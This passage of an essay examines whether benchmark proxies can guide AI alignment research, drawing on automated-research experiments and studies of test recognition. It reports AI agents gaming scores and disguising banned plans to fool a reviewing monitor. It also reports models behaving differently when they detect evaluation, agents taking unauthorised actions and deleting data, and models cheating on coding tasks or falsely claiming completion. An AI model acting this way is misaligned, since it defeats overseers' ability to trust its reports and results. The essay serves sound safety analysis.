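- exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

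For each failure, the system worked as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data.
4. The agent trained the flawed model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
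5. All five agents saw the result and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the training had closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The program then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 37% but the geometric mean is 29%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest number. The program also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

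The best method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents hadn't been told about. These methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always helped in longer conversations in which an AI auditor called Petri tried to provoke misbehaviour. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains didn't carry over to others, which supports Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's case for using many proxies. The improvements were partial. In two sycophancy runs, for example, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

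Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150.

The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not test an idea and improve it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct one. In a fairer test of whether human guidance helps, they ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, and the results were similar.

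Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, they reran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, as one might expect when the highest score wins. In others, they imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, or disguised a banned plan so that the reviewer would approve it. The agents had the same temptation to inflate a number as officers reporting body counts, but monitors read their notes and caught these attempts, and none became a reported result. However, Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitors haven't been tested against agents that are.

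In a final experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's score in Petri's audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training. The agents had used Petri's audits to choose their data, so the audits weren't an independent test.

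Chen and colleagues say they chose these problems partly because public benchmarks already measured them. This is Yankelovich's first step, which he thought was fine as far as it goes. They left out harder problems, such as eliciting latent knowledge, that nobody has a trustworthy way to score. Their method also can't find failures too new or rare to have a benchmark. They didn't check whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks, or look for failures that emerge only when an agent works for days. Concluding from this study that machines can now do alignment research would be Yankelovich's second step, because it disregards everything the scores leave out.

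*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the risk grows when AI agents also do the work that is hard to check. Training rewards agents for research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents built from the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly declaring a system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all fail when it is, the chance is at least 5%. An overall safety assessment that treated the errors as independent would then be far too confident.

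### Tests that a model can recognise

Most behavioural tests assume that a model acts in a test as it would in use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation served a real need or measured the model's performance. Some questions worked better for some models, so the researchers chose the best set of up to five questions for each model.

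The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. A model scoring 0.89, given one transcript of each kind, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families. In Anthropic's family, the scores rose from 0.76 to 0.88 and then 0.89.

These figures measure what a model can notice when asked, so they are closer to an upper limit on what it notices unprompted. They also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writing model accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic.

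It is less clear whether models act differently once they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias, which shows that models' behaviour can change when they believe they are being tested. It also suggests that the models hadn't recognised the original test, since the note would have made little difference if they had.

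Other studies found much smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models differed by more than 1% in how often they complied with requests in the two kinds of setting. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested changed how often some models acted covertly, but barely changed the answers of several publicly available ones. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that detecting a test and behaving differently in it are only weakly linked, though it examined the behaviour in depth in only one model.

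Models' written reasoning is a poor guide to what they have noticed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, but cautions that this is only a lower limit on how often they noticed. The rate can also change quickly. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning being tested in 20% of cases to 80% during training.

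A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is only partly comparable to an officer in Vietnam who inflated a body count. The officer changed the report but not the battlefield, so anyone who counted captured weapons could see the discrepancy. The model changes its actual behaviour, and the tester records that behaviour correctly. A closer comparison would be a village chief who slept in his hamlet only on nights when the American adviser was due. More visits wouldn't expose him if he always knew they were coming. The model also needn't intend to deceive anyone, since training can reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests without anyone noticing the pattern.

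The direction of the error is also harder to guess in tests of AI models. Officers had reason only to inflate the body count, so officials in Washington knew which way to correct it. As Li and colleagues point out, a model might behave better in a test because it expects to be judged, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. By contrast, the military command in Saigon never declined to report a body count for that reason.

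Testers can look for the difference by comparing tests with records of real use, or by altering the internal signals that go with recognising a test and checking whether the behaviour changes. In one study of the second kind, researchers trained a model to add optional type labels to its Python code only when it thought it was being evaluated. When they pushed its internal state towards "deployment", it added the labels less often. The flaw was again planted, but the researchers knew the right answer and the method moved the model towards it.

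### What failures in real use can show

Many people use current AI systems every day, so they notice some failures quickly. Li and colleagues' collection includes logs of real sessions in which AI agents took unauthorised actions, went beyond their instructions or deleted data. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

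If the goal is for present systems to do what their users intend, developers can check directly whether they have met it by looking for failures like these. A developer who wrongly believed that a new training method had stopped agents from deleting files would find out within weeks. The cardiologists of the 1980s had no such warning, because a few deaths among heart patients looked normal.

If the target is an AI system far more capable than people, present failures are only a proxy. They can show that a method doesn't work even on today's systems, but their disappearance would be much weaker evidence that the method would work later, because a more capable system might hide its misbehaviour. Macroeconomic models similarly passed a regular check against the real economy for 15 years, but the check didn't cover a banking crisis.

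An optimist can reasonably answer that visible failures suggest dangerous ones will come with warnings. Agents that cheat on tests and delete files show early, clumsy forms of what critics fear, while people can still correct them. Wentworth replies that the deadliest problems give no such feedback. The logs can't settle this because they don't include failures that nobody noticed.

### Two readings of each condition

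The historical cases suggested five conditions for relying on a proxy. People can disagree about whether the same alignment research meets any of them.

| Condition | Optimist's reading | Critic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy acts on the cause | Training changes the same model that people will use | Training may change how the model answers and leave its goals alone |
| Someone checks the target soon | Users expose failures within weeks | They expose only visible failures, in systems too weak to do great harm |
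| Nobody can easily raise the score without improving the target | Hidden benchmarks and monitors caught the agents that cheated | The model under test can recognise the test, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide |
| Some effort stays on the target | Automating the easy work frees people for the hard work | Machines that cost $4 an hour will multiply the measurable work much faster |
| Someone has tested transfer against known answers | Planted flaws supply the answers, and methods worked on larger models | Nobody knows the answer for a flaw that a capable model is hiding |

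The optimist has the stronger argument about present systems. Chen and colleagues' tests on withheld benchmarks and larger models are stronger evidence of transfer than the ALS researchers had before they gave minocycline to patients. The third condition is the most worrying for both sides, because models are getting better at recognising tests and researchers still disagree about how much that matters.

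The fourth condition depends on what people do with the time they save. Carlsmith expects that a great deal of automated experimental work will improve how people check conceptual research, for example by testing whether one AI system can help a person judge another's argument. He also points out that companies have reason to solve the same problem, because they want AI systems to do other hard-to-judge work, such as business strategy. But he warns that the solutions may come too late and that people may not invest enough in the work.

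### Late errors and changing models

A mistake discovered late could do more harm in alignment research than in any of the historical cases. The doctors who ran the heart-rhythm trial stopped the drugs once they saw the deaths, and medicine learned from the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an overconfident safety assessment could put a misaligned system into use before anyone caught the error, with potentially catastrophic results. In that case, seeing the harm would come too late to help. They acknowledge that people dispute how large this risk is, and the argument is much weaker if each system is only slightly more capable than the one before.

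When a mistake can't be undone, even a weak test is worth running, but misreading the result is also more dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous, and a test catches half of the dangerous systems and never fails a safe one. If the system fails, holding it back prevents a disaster. If it passes, there is still about a 5% chance that it is dangerous. A company that would have held the system back at 10% might treat the pass as proof of safety and release it, without knowing the remaining risk.

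The other difference is that the object of study keeps changing. Morgan's successors can still buy fruit flies much like his, and what he learned about the flies in 1910 is still true. AI companies replace their models within months, and a finding about one model may not hold for the next. The heart-rhythm trial ran for 22 months before the investigators stopped the two drugs. A study of one AI model that took as long would probably describe a system that few people still used.

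Rapid change also lets researchers test transfer repeatedly, which biologists could rarely do. They could use one generation of models to predict how the next will misbehave, or whether a fix will still work, and check the prediction a few months later. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to make such forecasts by practicing on past generations, whose outcomes are already known. This would be closer to the yeast experiment than anything researchers have done with planted flaws.

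A good record would take a long time to build. If a method had worked on six generations in a row, its chance of failing on the next could still plausibly be as high as 39%. That figure assumes the next step is like the earlier ones. If abilities jump suddenly, as Soares expects, six successes would be as poor a guide to the next system as 15 calm years were to 2008.
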